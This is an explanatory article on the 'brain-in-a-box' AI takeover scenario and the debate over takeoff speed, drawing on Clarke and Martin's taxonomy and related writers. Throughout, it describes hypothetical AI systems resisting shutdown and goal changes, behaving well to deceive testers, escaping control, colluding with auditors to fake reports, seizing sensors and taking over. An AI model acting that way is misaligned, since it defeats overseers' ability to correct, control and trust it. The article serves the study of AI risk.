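# The outer-misaligned brain-in-a-box scenario: one AI system, a sudden jump and the wrong objective

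## What the scenario says and how it differs from the others

The outer-misaligned brain-in-a-box scenario describes how humanity could lose control of its future to artificial intelligence. An organisation trains an AI system that, within a very short time, becomes far more capable than people at every task, while the world around it has changed little. The system pursues exactly the crude objective that its training rewarded, such as raising production. Nobody can stop it, and it takes control.

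The label comes from *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, which Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin (2021) posted on 8 September on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. Writers had by then proposed a good number of takeover stories, and Clarke and Martin had been confused for a while about how the stories related to one another and what assumptions each relied on. A second post, *Investigating AI Takeover Scenarios*, looked at the social and technical assumptions behind the same stories. Both posts open with a warning that much of the work is interpretation of other people's scenarios and could be wrong. Martin and Clarke (2021) presented the two posts together on 27 September in *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?*

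The paper defines AI takeover as a future in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions. People might survive such a future. The paper calls the outer-misaligned brain-in-a-box scenario the "classic" version. It is the one most readers remember from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a self-improving system could outpace all opposition.

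### Where the name comes from

The "box" in "brain in a box" is the system's own housing, and the phrase conveys that everything needed for superintelligence fits in one place. Elsewhere in AI safety, a "box" often means an enclosure for holding a dangerous system, such as a computer cut off from the internet.

The phrase "brain in a box" goes back at least to a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then of the Singularity Institute. They argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, as LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records, and in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky uses the words "brain in a box in a basement" and admits he stole them from somebody else. He pictured a programming team, like those of the time, that adds some deep insight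 of its own to the published ones, works in its basement for a while and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. This leads to an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress speeds up sharply.

In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson (2011) thought it quite unlikely that one team could go from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks, but he and Yudkowsky agreed on what the scenario was. A passage from Hanson's book *Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, describes a single system and a small supporting team that start with resources that are tiny on a global scale. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, still uses "brain in a box" to mean that a small team with very little computing power takes an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months.

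Clarke and Martin kept the single system and the speed of Yudkowsky's sketch, but their version doesn't require a basement, a small team or cheap hardware. A large company's flagship model would fit if it jumped ahead fast enough. Clarke and Martin also say where the system's goal comes from, which Yudkowsky's sketch did not.

### Goals, takeoff and control

Developers train an AI system by scoring its behaviour with an objective function and adjusting the system to raise the score. Outer misalignment occurs when the objective function rewards something other than what people want. Clarke and Martin treat this as a matter of degree. A function that rewards a system for trying to help its operators is near one end of the scale, and "maximise paperclips", which captures nothing that anyone values, is at the other.

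Inner misalignment is a different failure, in which the system ends up with a goal that differs from the objective function, whether or not that function was a good one. Human evolution is a rough analogy, since natural selection favoured genetic fitness but produced people who care about many other things. In training, a subgoal such as gaining resources may raise the score so reliably that the system comes to value it for its own sake.

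In the outer-misaligned scenario, the system learns the objective it was trained on, but that objective is bad. Clarke and Martin credit the researcher Richard Ngo with a point they think people underrate, which is that the superintelligence understands quite well what humans want. It probably destroys the world because it doesn't care about what they want, not because it takes its instructions too literally.

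Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers use the word loosely. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that was already circulating in 2021, separates five meanings:

- fast: the passage takes little time;
- discontinuous: it goes much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted;
- concentrated: it leaves one actor, or one AI system, with far more powerful AI capabilities than anyone else;
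- an intelligence explosion: AI-driven feedback loops produce explosive growth for at least some period;
- recursive self-improvement: one particular system repeatedly improves itself.

These features can occur separately. For example, progress might be fast and still on trend, with nobody far ahead. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, cites a different measure from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who counts takeoff as slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Clarke and Martin call a scenario fast if it involves a sudden jump in capabilities, much faster than past progress would suggest, which combines Carlsmith's "fast" with his "discontinuous". The brain-in-a-box scenario in its usual form has all five features, which is a good part of why people misunderstand each other when they argue about it.

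Decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to overcome all opposition and control the future. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, quotes the definition as an advantage sufficient "to achieve complete world domination".

With these terms in hand, the scenario comes down to six assumptions:

- A single, highly agentic AI system takes over. "Agentic" means that it has large-scale goals in the physical world and can carry out long-term plans on its own.
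- It becomes superintelligent rapidly, and on all human tasks.
- The world at that moment is broadly like today's (the authors were writing in 2021), without an economy that AI already runs.
- The objective function is misspecified, and the system really does pursue it.
- Competitive pressure is of little importance. A race may have tempted the developer to skimp on safety, but the story works without one.
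- The takeover becomes irreversible once the system has undergone an intelligence explosion.

### Three variables, eight entries

Clarke and Martin sort seven scenarios by whether there is a sudden jump in capabilities, whether one system takes over (unipolar) or many do (multipolar), and whether the misalignment is outer or inner. Counting the outer and inner versions of brain-in-a-box separately gives eight entries. Every scenario on the list involves highly agentic, generally capable AI, so agency and generality don't distinguish them.

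| Scenario | Speed | Systems | Misalignment | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer-misaligned brain-in-a-box | Fast | One | Outer | After the intelligence explosion |
| Inner-misaligned brain-in-a-box | Fast | One | Inner | After the intelligence explosion |
| Flash Economy | Fast (months) | Several | Outer | By about the second year, when the systems' facilities are too well defended |
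| What failure looks like, part 1 | Slow | Many | Outer, mild | No discrete point |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Slow | Many | Outer, worse | Sooner than in part 1 |
| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer, severe | Sooner still |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Slow | Many | Inner | In a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | Slow | One, in the end | Either | When the leading system can defeat all opposition |

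Christiano wrote *Another (outer) alignment failure story* and both parts of *What failure looks like*. The researcher Andrew Critch wrote Flash Economy and Production Web, and Daniel Kokotajlo described the soft takeoff.

Three of the slow scenarios share the same broad labels, so the variables distinguish them only if misalignment is treated as a matter of degree. Clarke and Martin describe the objective function as a "sensory window", a huge set of camera feeds and statistics that training teaches the systems to keep looking good. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, the window is wide. Systems pursue figures such as reported crime or reported life satisfaction, and the world still looks fairly good to people as they lose control of it. Clarke and Martin put the chance that the systems leave some humans alone at maybe 50:50.

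People have a narrower window for fixing problems in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors and reports nonexistent revenue. People respond with better sensors and adjusted rewards, which works for a time. Eventually, it becomes easier for the systems to seize the sensors than to improve the world. Accidents like the one at the factory are warning shots, small or medium-sized failures that reveal the problem before a catastrophe. The authors expect more warning shots when the objective function is worse.

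Part 2 of *What failure looks like* has no such window. The systems have picked up some unrelated goal in training, for example "don't get shut down". They obey while they are weak and seize power when a conflict, natural disaster or cyberattack has weakened everyone else.

Clarke and Martin suspect that most people who believe in a sudden takeover worry more about the inner-misaligned version of the brain-in-a-box scenario than the outer-misaligned one. They are not sure the distinction matters in practice, because either system would seek influence and be able to get a decisive advantage. One possible exception they allow is that people might have a better chance of bargaining with an outer-misaligned system, or blackmailing it, early in its development, because humans can understand and threaten a goal like "maximise production".

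### "Maximise production" in three scenarios

Three of the entries share the objective "maximise production", so a reader can hold the misalignment roughly fixed and vary the rest.

In the brain-in-a-box version, one organisation trains one system on this objective. The jump comes before anyone has built the system into the economy, so it starts with no factories, money or drones of its own. It has to be capable enough to acquire them and win despite whatever opposition it provokes. Once it has won, its goal gives it no reason to spare the resources people live on.

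The Flash Economy also begins with a breakthrough, but a leak or a decision to share the research spreads it before one group can monopolise it. Several systems become superintelligent over some months. To avoid conflict, they divide the Earth and the space above it into conical sectors, and each controls a large share of production in an industry such as construction, electricity or telecoms. The first year is wonderful for humans. Many get free housing and food, and the systems shape the news to keep everyone pleased. By the second year, any state that tries to slow things down falls behind economically, and human opposition is futile. The systems then use up or destroy arable land, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the systems don't.

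In the Production Web, the same outcome develops over years. AI systems that serve particular market niches link up, with little planning or testing, into an economy aimed at output. The signs that humans are losing control are obvious, but shareholders and others who profit have the money and the motive to weaken regulation.

A takeover by several systems can get its resources differently from a takeover by one. In the Flash Economy, people welcome the systems and come to depend on them for a time, so the systems don't need to be able to take over from nothing. The two scenarios can also differ in speed, since Critch's takes months and some versions of brain-in-a-box take days or weeks. If the scenario takes years instead of months, there is time for alignment research and regulation, and the writer has to explain why neither worked. What happens to people at the end is much the same in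 all three scenarios.

### One winner without the sudden jump

A single AI system can also win without a sudden jump, as in Kokotajlo's soft takeoff scenario. Progress there is much faster than today's but incremental, and many AI systems, misaligned to varying degrees, work across the economy and mostly follow the rules. Then one of them buys more hardware and puts more effort into improving itself. It does more research, pulls further ahead, and eventually defeats everyone, including rival AIs. The ending is much like brain-in-a-box, except that AI has already transformed the world by then.

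How likely this is depends on what speeds up. In a comment under the first post, the authors describe two limiting cases. If AI progress accelerates so much that one year brings as much progress as a hundred years would at today's pace, while the rest of society keeps its old pace, a project with a one-year lead has roughly a century's advantage. If everything accelerates together, getting a one-year lead is as hard as getting a hundred-year lead would be now. They expect something between the two. They also expect AI development to speed up more than the sharing of new advances, which depends on human institutions, so a faster takeoff should favour a single winner by some very uncertain amount.

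### What each kind of story has to assume

The second post compares the scenarios on four further characteristics: the crucial decisions people must make for the takeover to happen, the competitive pressures to deploy dangerous AI, the capabilities the AI needs to take over, and the "hackability" of alignment, meaning how far short-term fixes are enough to keep systems behaving well. Martin and Clarke find that fast and slow stories need different assumptions to be plausible.

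Brain-in-a-box requires few human mistakes. Someone chooses to develop the system, and someone may then choose to deploy it, for profit or for a worse reason such as terrorism. If nobody deploys it, the system persuades people to release it during testing or escapes. After that there is no time for fixes, so hackability is irrelevant, as are the pressures that might keep a dangerous product on the market. The authors suggest that a scenario is less plausible the more decisions have to go wrong for it to happen, and by that measure brain-in-a-box is relatively plausible.

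The scenario assumes a system capable of winning a decisive advantage, or something near it, from almost nothing. It is hard to say how much capability that takes, and the authors describe two conflicting intuitions. The economic one is that a project must hold a substantial fraction of the world's output, military power or computing hardware to beat the rest of the world. The historical one is that individuals with no great advantage over their fellows have gained enormous power. Hitler controlled a microscopic share of the world's resources in 1920 and a significant share twenty years later, and by the authors' figures Cyrus the Great at one point ruled just under half of humanity. These cases seem to support a sudden takeover less well than a slow one, because both men needed years and rose by commanding armies and states that other people had built.

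*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) divides the fast story more finely, into a chain of conditions that must all hold. "Fast" there means minutes to a couple of weeks, so even the Flash Economy would count as slow. The chain can hold where a machine capable of catastrophe already exists behind a narrow authorisation barrier, or where the decisive leverage is purely digital. It fails where the system has to invent something physical, because real-world testing takes too long however intelligent the system is. This fits Martin and Clarke's guess that a takeover from a weak start would rely on persuasion and hacking to capture existing infrastructure. It counts against versions in which the system quickly invents new technology, such as nanotechnology, and uses it to win.

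Slow scenarios can work with less capable systems, because people have already given them control of factories, money and decisions. But these scenarios have to explain why many actors keep deploying dangerous technology for years. In the Production Web, this requires very strong economic incentives and an inadequate response to a series of small disasters. Patches to alignment must also work well enough to keep the systems useful for a while, but eventually fail.

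People may or may not behave like this, and the second post gives an analogy for each possibility. States did not use nuclear weapons in every war where they might have brought a temporary advantage, which suggests that people would not. Climate change suggests that they would. As Carlsmith notes, the problem kept growing even though the greenhouse effect was first calculated in 1896 and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Which analogy fits better depends largely on how soon the damage shows and whether it falls on those who caused it.

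Martin and Clarke also created new scenarios by changing these settings. One keeps the single winner of the soft takeoff but makes taking over easier. The winning system is hardly more capable than its rivals, but it has one advantage, perhaps exceptional manipulation or a specific deadly technology, to which human society happens to be vulnerable. This scenario doesn't require a huge lead in general ability, but it does assume that such a weakness exists and that a fairly narrow system could find it.

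### Carlsmith's report and the brain in a box

In the comments on the first post, Shah and Martin discussed how much of the wider case for AI risk applies to the sudden version. The post had credited Carlsmith with elaborating part 2 of *What failure looks like*. Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, objected that Carlsmith's analysis applied to all the scenarios. Martin partly agreed, suggesting that it probably covered all of them except brain-in-a-box. In Martin's reading, Carlsmith's report describes people deliberately deploying dangerous AI on a large scale, and many of the corrective mechanisms it discusses would have no time to work if a system's capabilities exploded almost at once. Martin also quoted the passage in which Carlsmith lists the five kinds of takeoff and declines to assume any of them.

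Shah answered that not assuming something is different from assuming it is false, and Carlsmith agreed. The analysis was meant to cover inner and outer misalignment, one system or many, and fast or slow takeoff, as long as the systems end up seeking power and this leads to existential catastrophe.

That settles what the report was for. Martin still had a point about its contents, and Carlsmith partly conceded it, acknowledging that some of the discussion was there to answer people who believe that without a brain-in-a-box-like scenario "we're fine". This is why the report has pages on deployment decisions, warning shots and correction, for which there is much less opportunity when a system goes from unremarkable to unstoppable in a few weeks. Someone could accept nearly everything in those pages and still think a sudden takeover by one system very unlikely.

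## The case that one system could seize power from nothing

People who expect a sudden takeover argue for it in steps. An AI system near human level becomes far more intelligent in a short time, well before any rival does. Whatever its goal is, more resources and freedom from interference would help it succeed, and its intelligence gives it no reason to care about people. Its lead is then large enough for it to take control of the world, even though it starts with almost nothing. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Byrnes each argue for the sudden jump in a different way.

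### Bostrom's formula

In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it (optimization power) divided by how hard it is to improve (recalcitrance). At first, developers supply nearly all the effort. The system contributes more as it becomes more capable, and beyond a point Bostrom calls the crossover, it contributes most of the effort. Each improvement then increases the effort that goes into the next one.

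Ordinary tools also help improve themselves, but only weakly. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, gives the example of Google making its search product 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. A product that also organised employees' thoughts would speed up their work much more.

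A small example shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Give a system an intelligence of 1, in arbitrary units, since Bostrom provides none. Its developers contribute 1 unit of effort, and the system contributes as many units as it has intelligence, so the total is 2. If recalcitrance starts at 10, intelligence begins to rise at 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 units a month. What happens after that depends on how recalcitrance changes:

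| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 | 5.6 | 21 | 72 |
| Rises in proportion to total effort | 3.4 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Rises with the square of total effort | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

With constant recalcitrance, growth is exponential and total effort doubles about every seven months. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to effort, there is no explosion, because the system gains the same 0.2 units every month, which is 20% of its intelligence at the start but only about 2% three years later. *Don't Fear the Reaper* uses this contrast to argue against Bostrom, and suggests that recalcitrance might well rise because a system finds the easy improvements first.

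*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* considers both constant and falling recalcitrance. If recalcitrance halves each time total effort doubles, intelligence in this example becomes infinite after ten months. No real system could do that, so something outside the model would have to limit its growth.

Bostrom had several reasons to expect that AI would be easy to improve around human level, which he called low recalcitrance. Researchers might have everything ready except one key insight. A project could buy much more hardware, and a system that reads quickly could absorb the whole internet. He concluded that takeoff would probably be fast (minutes to days) or moderate (months to years), though he didn't exclude a slow one lasting decades. The guide calls the case weak, partly because developers would probably have used the spare hardware and text before reaching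 human level, as they have since done with language models.

The formula treats improvement as continuous, but a real system has to design a change, make it, and then use the improved version to design the next. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that, however large the gain from each loop, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the time per loop shrinks towards zero. A system that needs three months to train its successor can't go through ten generations in days or weeks, so a takeoff that fast requires either very short loops or one enormous step.

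### Yudkowsky's local jump

Bostrom's formula leaves open whether one project would take off or many. Yudkowsky has long argued that one would. His 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, frames the question in terms of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability a system gains by applying its existing ability to improving itself.

Much of Yudkowsky's evidence comes from human evolution. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar general plan, but only humans built cities and computers. This suggests that the returns to better brains don't fall off steeply near the human level. Early humans had no way to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI system could work directly on its own design. Yudkowsky also thinks human brains are very inefficient and human institutions even more so, which would make it fairly easy for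 an AI to do better than both at AI research.

He compares the jump to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly less than one other to split, but grows until something stops it if the average is slightly more than one. In the same way, a project might be only a little ahead of its rivals when its system crosses the threshold, and out of their reach soon afterwards. This requires the project to keep most of its gains to itself, and Hanson disputed that it would.

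Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, kept part of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They still argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would defeat humanity. They also argue that developers get only one real try, because whatever developers learn from systems too weak to take over has to work on the first system that can.

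In the book's illustrative story, however, the AI comes from a large company rather than a basement. The company trains the system, called Sable, on an enormous number of chips. Sable escapes before it is superintelligent. It builds up its influence before making itself smarter, because it can't yet be sure that a smarter version would keep its goals. The book's argument therefore doesn't depend on an overnight intelligence explosion. Sable also doesn't pursue the objective its developers trained it on, so the story is closer to the inner-misaligned version of brain-in-a-box.

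### Byrnes's jump without self-improvement

Byrnes defends something much closer to the original brain-in-a-box scenario. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he acknowledges that most safety researchers now consider that scenario somewhere between extremely unlikely and already disproved. He thinks this is because they expect large language models to develop into superintelligence, whereas he expects it to come from a different, brain-like kind of AI.

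Byrnes first argues that the brain must use a fairly simple learning algorithm, because its design has to fit in the human genome. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with that same design, unmodified. Nobody yet knows how this algorithm works in the cortex, so he thinks a much more powerful kind of AI remains to be discovered.

He then makes some striking estimates:

- Moving from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, the forecast *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of work cross the same gap.
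- It would take between zero and two years of elapsed time. A single training run might pass both thresholds within a week.
- One consumer gaming chip might be enough to train a system of human level and speed. Byrnes expects researchers to use something more like ten data-centre chips, which are still cheap and almost impossible to track.

Byrnes thinks the gap is so small because of how such a system would learn. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but does little to help them go beyond what people know. Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it well past that level takes very little more. In his view, most of the difficult work on brain-like AI would likewise be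 done by the time it did anything impressive.

In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) would be so low over this range that ordinary human effort would produce a sharp takeoff. Self-improvement could follow, but Byrnes thinks it would only shorten an already short period. He disagrees with Yudkowsky here because he thinks an AI that is excellent at AI research would already have the general competence that makes it dangerous, so the critical step comes before self-improvement.

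Byrnes expects the system to become superintelligent while its developers are still testing it, before any deployment. The world could then still be "much like today's", as the scenario requires, and he doesn't have to assume secrecy or a race. The brain shows that an efficient learning algorithm can exist, but it is much weaker evidence that researchers would go from a useless version to a complete one in two years. Critics expect clumsier versions to come first. Byrnes also claims that language models will never reach superintelligence, a claim he says he isn't arguing for. He thinks the new kind of AI is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, but says that nobody knows.

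### Why a system would want control

A very intelligent system might still be harmless. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, offered two theses that together suggest it probably wouldn't be.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A system could be brilliant at physics and strategy and use all those abilities to make paperclips. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in theory and as physical machines. That is enough to answer the view that a system would become kind simply by becoming clever, but it leaves open which goals training tends to produce.

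The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that some things are useful for so many final goals that a wide range of agents would probably pursue them. A system whose goal is to maximise production has reason to stop people from switching it off, because it would then produce nothing. Its current goal also gives it reason to stop them from rewriting that goal, because less would be produced in future. Money, chips, factories, better technology and greater intelligence would all help it produce more. A system whose goal was to prove theorems would have most of the same reasons. Neither system would need to hate people or enjoy power to act this way. Some goals are exceptions, such as one that a system can achieve completely with a little effort, after which it can stop.

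But a system can get resources without taking over. If it would probably lose a fight, it may do better by trading with people and keeping its promises. Seizing control becomes the better option only when the system expects to succeed without losing too much in the process. This is one reason the sudden jump matters so much to the argument, since a system that improved gradually might spend years in a position where it did better by cooperating.

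### The phases of takeover

*Superintelligence 8*, the same reading group's guide to a later chapter, summarises how Bostrom thought a takeover might go:

1. Researchers build a "seed AI", which becomes increasingly helpful in improving itself.
2. The system becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and an intelligence explosion follows.
3. It prepares covertly. It makes a robust long-term plan, behaves well so as not to alarm anyone, and escapes human control if it needs to.
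4. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

By the end of the second phase, the system may have any of six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. A system needn't start with all six, because one that is good enough at AI research could give itself the others.

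During the covert phase, a system that aims to help and one that is waiting for a chance to seize power would both behave well, so testers could learn little from good behaviour about which one they had. This assumes that the system understands its situation before it does anything that reveals its aims, which is more likely if it passes quickly through the stage where it is ambitious but clumsy.

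### From intelligence to power

Even a large lead in intelligence might not bring control. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who points out that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom likens the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

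Martin and Clarke give two intuitions about how much a system would need to seize power. The economic one implies that the system must start out large or grow faster than the rest of the world for quite some time.

One reply is that growth might widen a lead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers economies whose growth rate rises with their size. Suppose two such economies follow the same growth curve, but one starts twice as large. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller hasn't yet doubled, and the larger is 11 times its size. A comment on the LessWrong post of the same name adds that copying might not close the gap. If AI in the leading country worked at 100 times human speed, people elsewhere without such AI would need months or years to reverse-engineer its products, too late to matter. Rivals with superhuman AI of their own would catch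 up faster.

This helps a leading country or a very large company much more than it helps a brain in a box, because whoever starts with the least grows the slowest on Forethought's curve. The scenario needs a system that can take resources it didn't produce, and on this point Byrnes has the better reply to the economic view. He uses the term "free energy" for opportunities nobody has yet exploited, such as poorly secured chips, profitable businesses nobody has started, and people open to manipulation. The amount depends on who is looking for it, so an environment with nothing left for a human to exploit could still have a great deal for a superintelligence.

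The system might not need to be much smarter than a person. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes) that human-level AIs could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they had enough resources. A single hidden system, though, would first have to get hold of the hardware to run that many.

Slow physical testing is one problem for versions in which the system wins by quickly inventing new technology. Another is that more research effort seems to have done little to speed up discovery. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* notes that the number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no clear acceleration in scientific or economic progress, although papers are a poor measure of thinking.

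Some writers argue from history that a modest advantage can be enough to seize power. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) looks at small European forces that conquered large regions within a few years. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor. Their technology was better than their opponents', but still pre-industrial. James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* makes a similar case from the Norman knights and from Portuguese captains, who used ships and artillery to control sea routes around much larger states.

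The best reply is that the conquerors had help that an AI might not get. Smallpox and other diseases devastated the Americas, the Inca empire had just been through a civil war, and tens of thousands of local allies fought alongside Cortés. Disease can't explain Afonso de Albuquerque's conquests for Portugal in the Indian Ocean, where people had lived with the same illnesses for centuries, but he took ports and sea lanes, not the great inland states. These are also famous successes, and a fair test would count the expeditions that failed.

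Cortés's allies could be evidence for either side. They show that he didn't win with 500 men alone, but also that he didn't need to bring an army, because he could recruit one by exploiting local hatred of the Aztecs. A very persuasive AI might do the same. Cortés still took two years, in full view of his enemies, while ships from the Caribbean brought him more men and supplies. An AI that needed that long would have to stay hidden or keep people from uniting against it, and it would depend on electricity and chips that humans controlled.

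## The case for gradual progress and many rivals

An AI that tried to seize power would have a much harder time if its opponents had nearly as capable systems working for them. Cortés, by contrast, never faced an Aztec army with guns and horses. Whether the AI would face such rivals depends on whether progress comes all at once in one place or in many smaller steps that other developers can match.

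### Many innovations, many firms

Hanson calls a sudden takeover by one small project's machine a "local explosion". In his 2014 reply to Bostrom on Overcoming Bias, he accepts that machines will eventually do nearly all mental work better than people, and that growth may then be very fast. But he can't see how one project would get so far ahead.

In his view, "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many specialised parts, or modules. A system that innovates well in most areas probably needs thousands of good modules, so one that innovates far better would need thousands of better ones. That is too much work for a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons. Feedback loops don't change this unless they are much stronger inside the project than outside it, because better software tools speed up everyone who can buy them.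 The project could keep its tools to itself, but it would then have less money to grow because it wouldn't be selling them.

Hanson compares Bostrom's readers to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that a powerful thing called industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal. That person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

Hanson's evidence is research on innovation in general, which finds that most of the value comes from many small advances. Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample, because it used no human knowledge of Go and played better without it. Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias' *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how earthquake sizes are distributed. Two big jumps in a row would be stronger evidence against gradual progress, and so would citations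 that were more concentrated on a few papers in machine learning than in other fields. A reader's comment under the post raises the harder case of the first nuclear bomb, where many of the improvements added nothing to the yield individually but together took it from zero to 22 kilotons.

Some of Hanson's argument has held up poorly. He thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and language models got their breadth from one general training recipe applied at huge scale, without thousands of separately built modules. The economic part has held up better, since the recipe spread quickly to many firms.

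He also allowed an exception for brain emulation, meaning a working copy of a particular human brain in software. He found a sudden gain plausible there because an emulation that almost works isn't very useful. Byrnes makes a similar claim about brain-like AI, so much of their disagreement is about whether a half-finished version of the brain's learning algorithm would be of any use.

### Weaker versions first

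Christiano was the leading gradualist by 2018, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He thinks Hanson's details about modules distract from a simpler argument. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world nearly as much. Economic growth would pass through 30% a year on its way from 3% to 3,000%. A "slow" takeoff in this sense means AI has large effects sooner, and any system that later tried to take over would face a world full of capable AI.

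Christiano answers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, and that humans became vastly more useful almost as a by-product. AI developers aim at usefulness from the start, so he expects it to rise more steadily.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky agreed that precursors always exist but denied that they have proportionate effects. The first nuclear reactor, he pointed out, very nearly worked an hour before its chain reaction started. He argued that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights needn't have 95% of the ability, and asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value. He added that regulation may keep even a very useful AI from showing up in economic statistics, because designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval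 takes months. He therefore expected economic growth to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly.

### Greenblatt and Byrnes on the missing bottleneck

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applied Christiano's reasoning to Byrnes's brain-like AI. He argued that even if a very different kind of AI exists, researchers will find a weaker form of it first. They will probably combine it with language models, and will run it on enormous clusters long before anyone can run it on a gaming chip. He expects someone with far more hardware to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before a single gaming chip could train a superintelligence. He thinks takeoff would last about six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

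He gave several probabilities, and called them unstable:

- about 3% that a small team with less computing power than 32 high-end data-centre chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI;
- about 10% that a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress arrives before AI can fully automate AI research;
- about 20% that such an advance arrives at some point before extremely powerful superintelligence.

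So Greenblatt takes sudden jumps fairly seriously. He doubts that a small team would make one from almost nothing.

They also disagree about Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero. Greenblatt notes that programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and that imitating human play got Go programs quite close to the best players. He estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times as much computation, which is a small increase by AI standards but more than a basement team could easily manage.

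Byrnes had anticipated part of this in *Foom & Doom 1*. He argued that a smooth path needs a bottleneck that lets the new kind of AI do impressive things but keeps it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He couldn't think of one. He added that researchers who got stuck could use about 100,000 neuroscience papers to help fill in the details.

Greenblatt suggested that progress could be gradual because early versions might be inefficient. They might need something like 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take real research. Another commenter suggested that the brain might rely on, say, 20 separate innovations. Evolution works by small changes that each have to be of some use, so the commenter expected an AI with only some of the innovations to be of some use too. A third commenter doubted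 this, because researchers who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until they add the last piece.

Byrnes answered that early versions of the new AI may well exist, but they won't do anything that language models can't already do, so few people will notice them. By the time the new AI does something new, it will be nearly finished. This answer gets stronger as language models improve, because the new AI has to be better to stand out. But that improvement also moves the scenario further from the one Clarke and Martin described, because the world before the jump will look less like that of 2021.

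### What researchers believed in 2020

A year before the taxonomy, Clarke surveyed safety and governance researchers with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett. They wrote to 135 people in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". In one scenario, labelled "Superintelligence", a single hostile system quickly became capable of world domination.

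The middle half of respondents gave this scenario between 5% and 20%. All five scenarios had medians of 10% to 12.5%, and "other" had a median of 20%. Respondents disagreed widely, and each option received 70% or more from at least one of them. Their median self-rated confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

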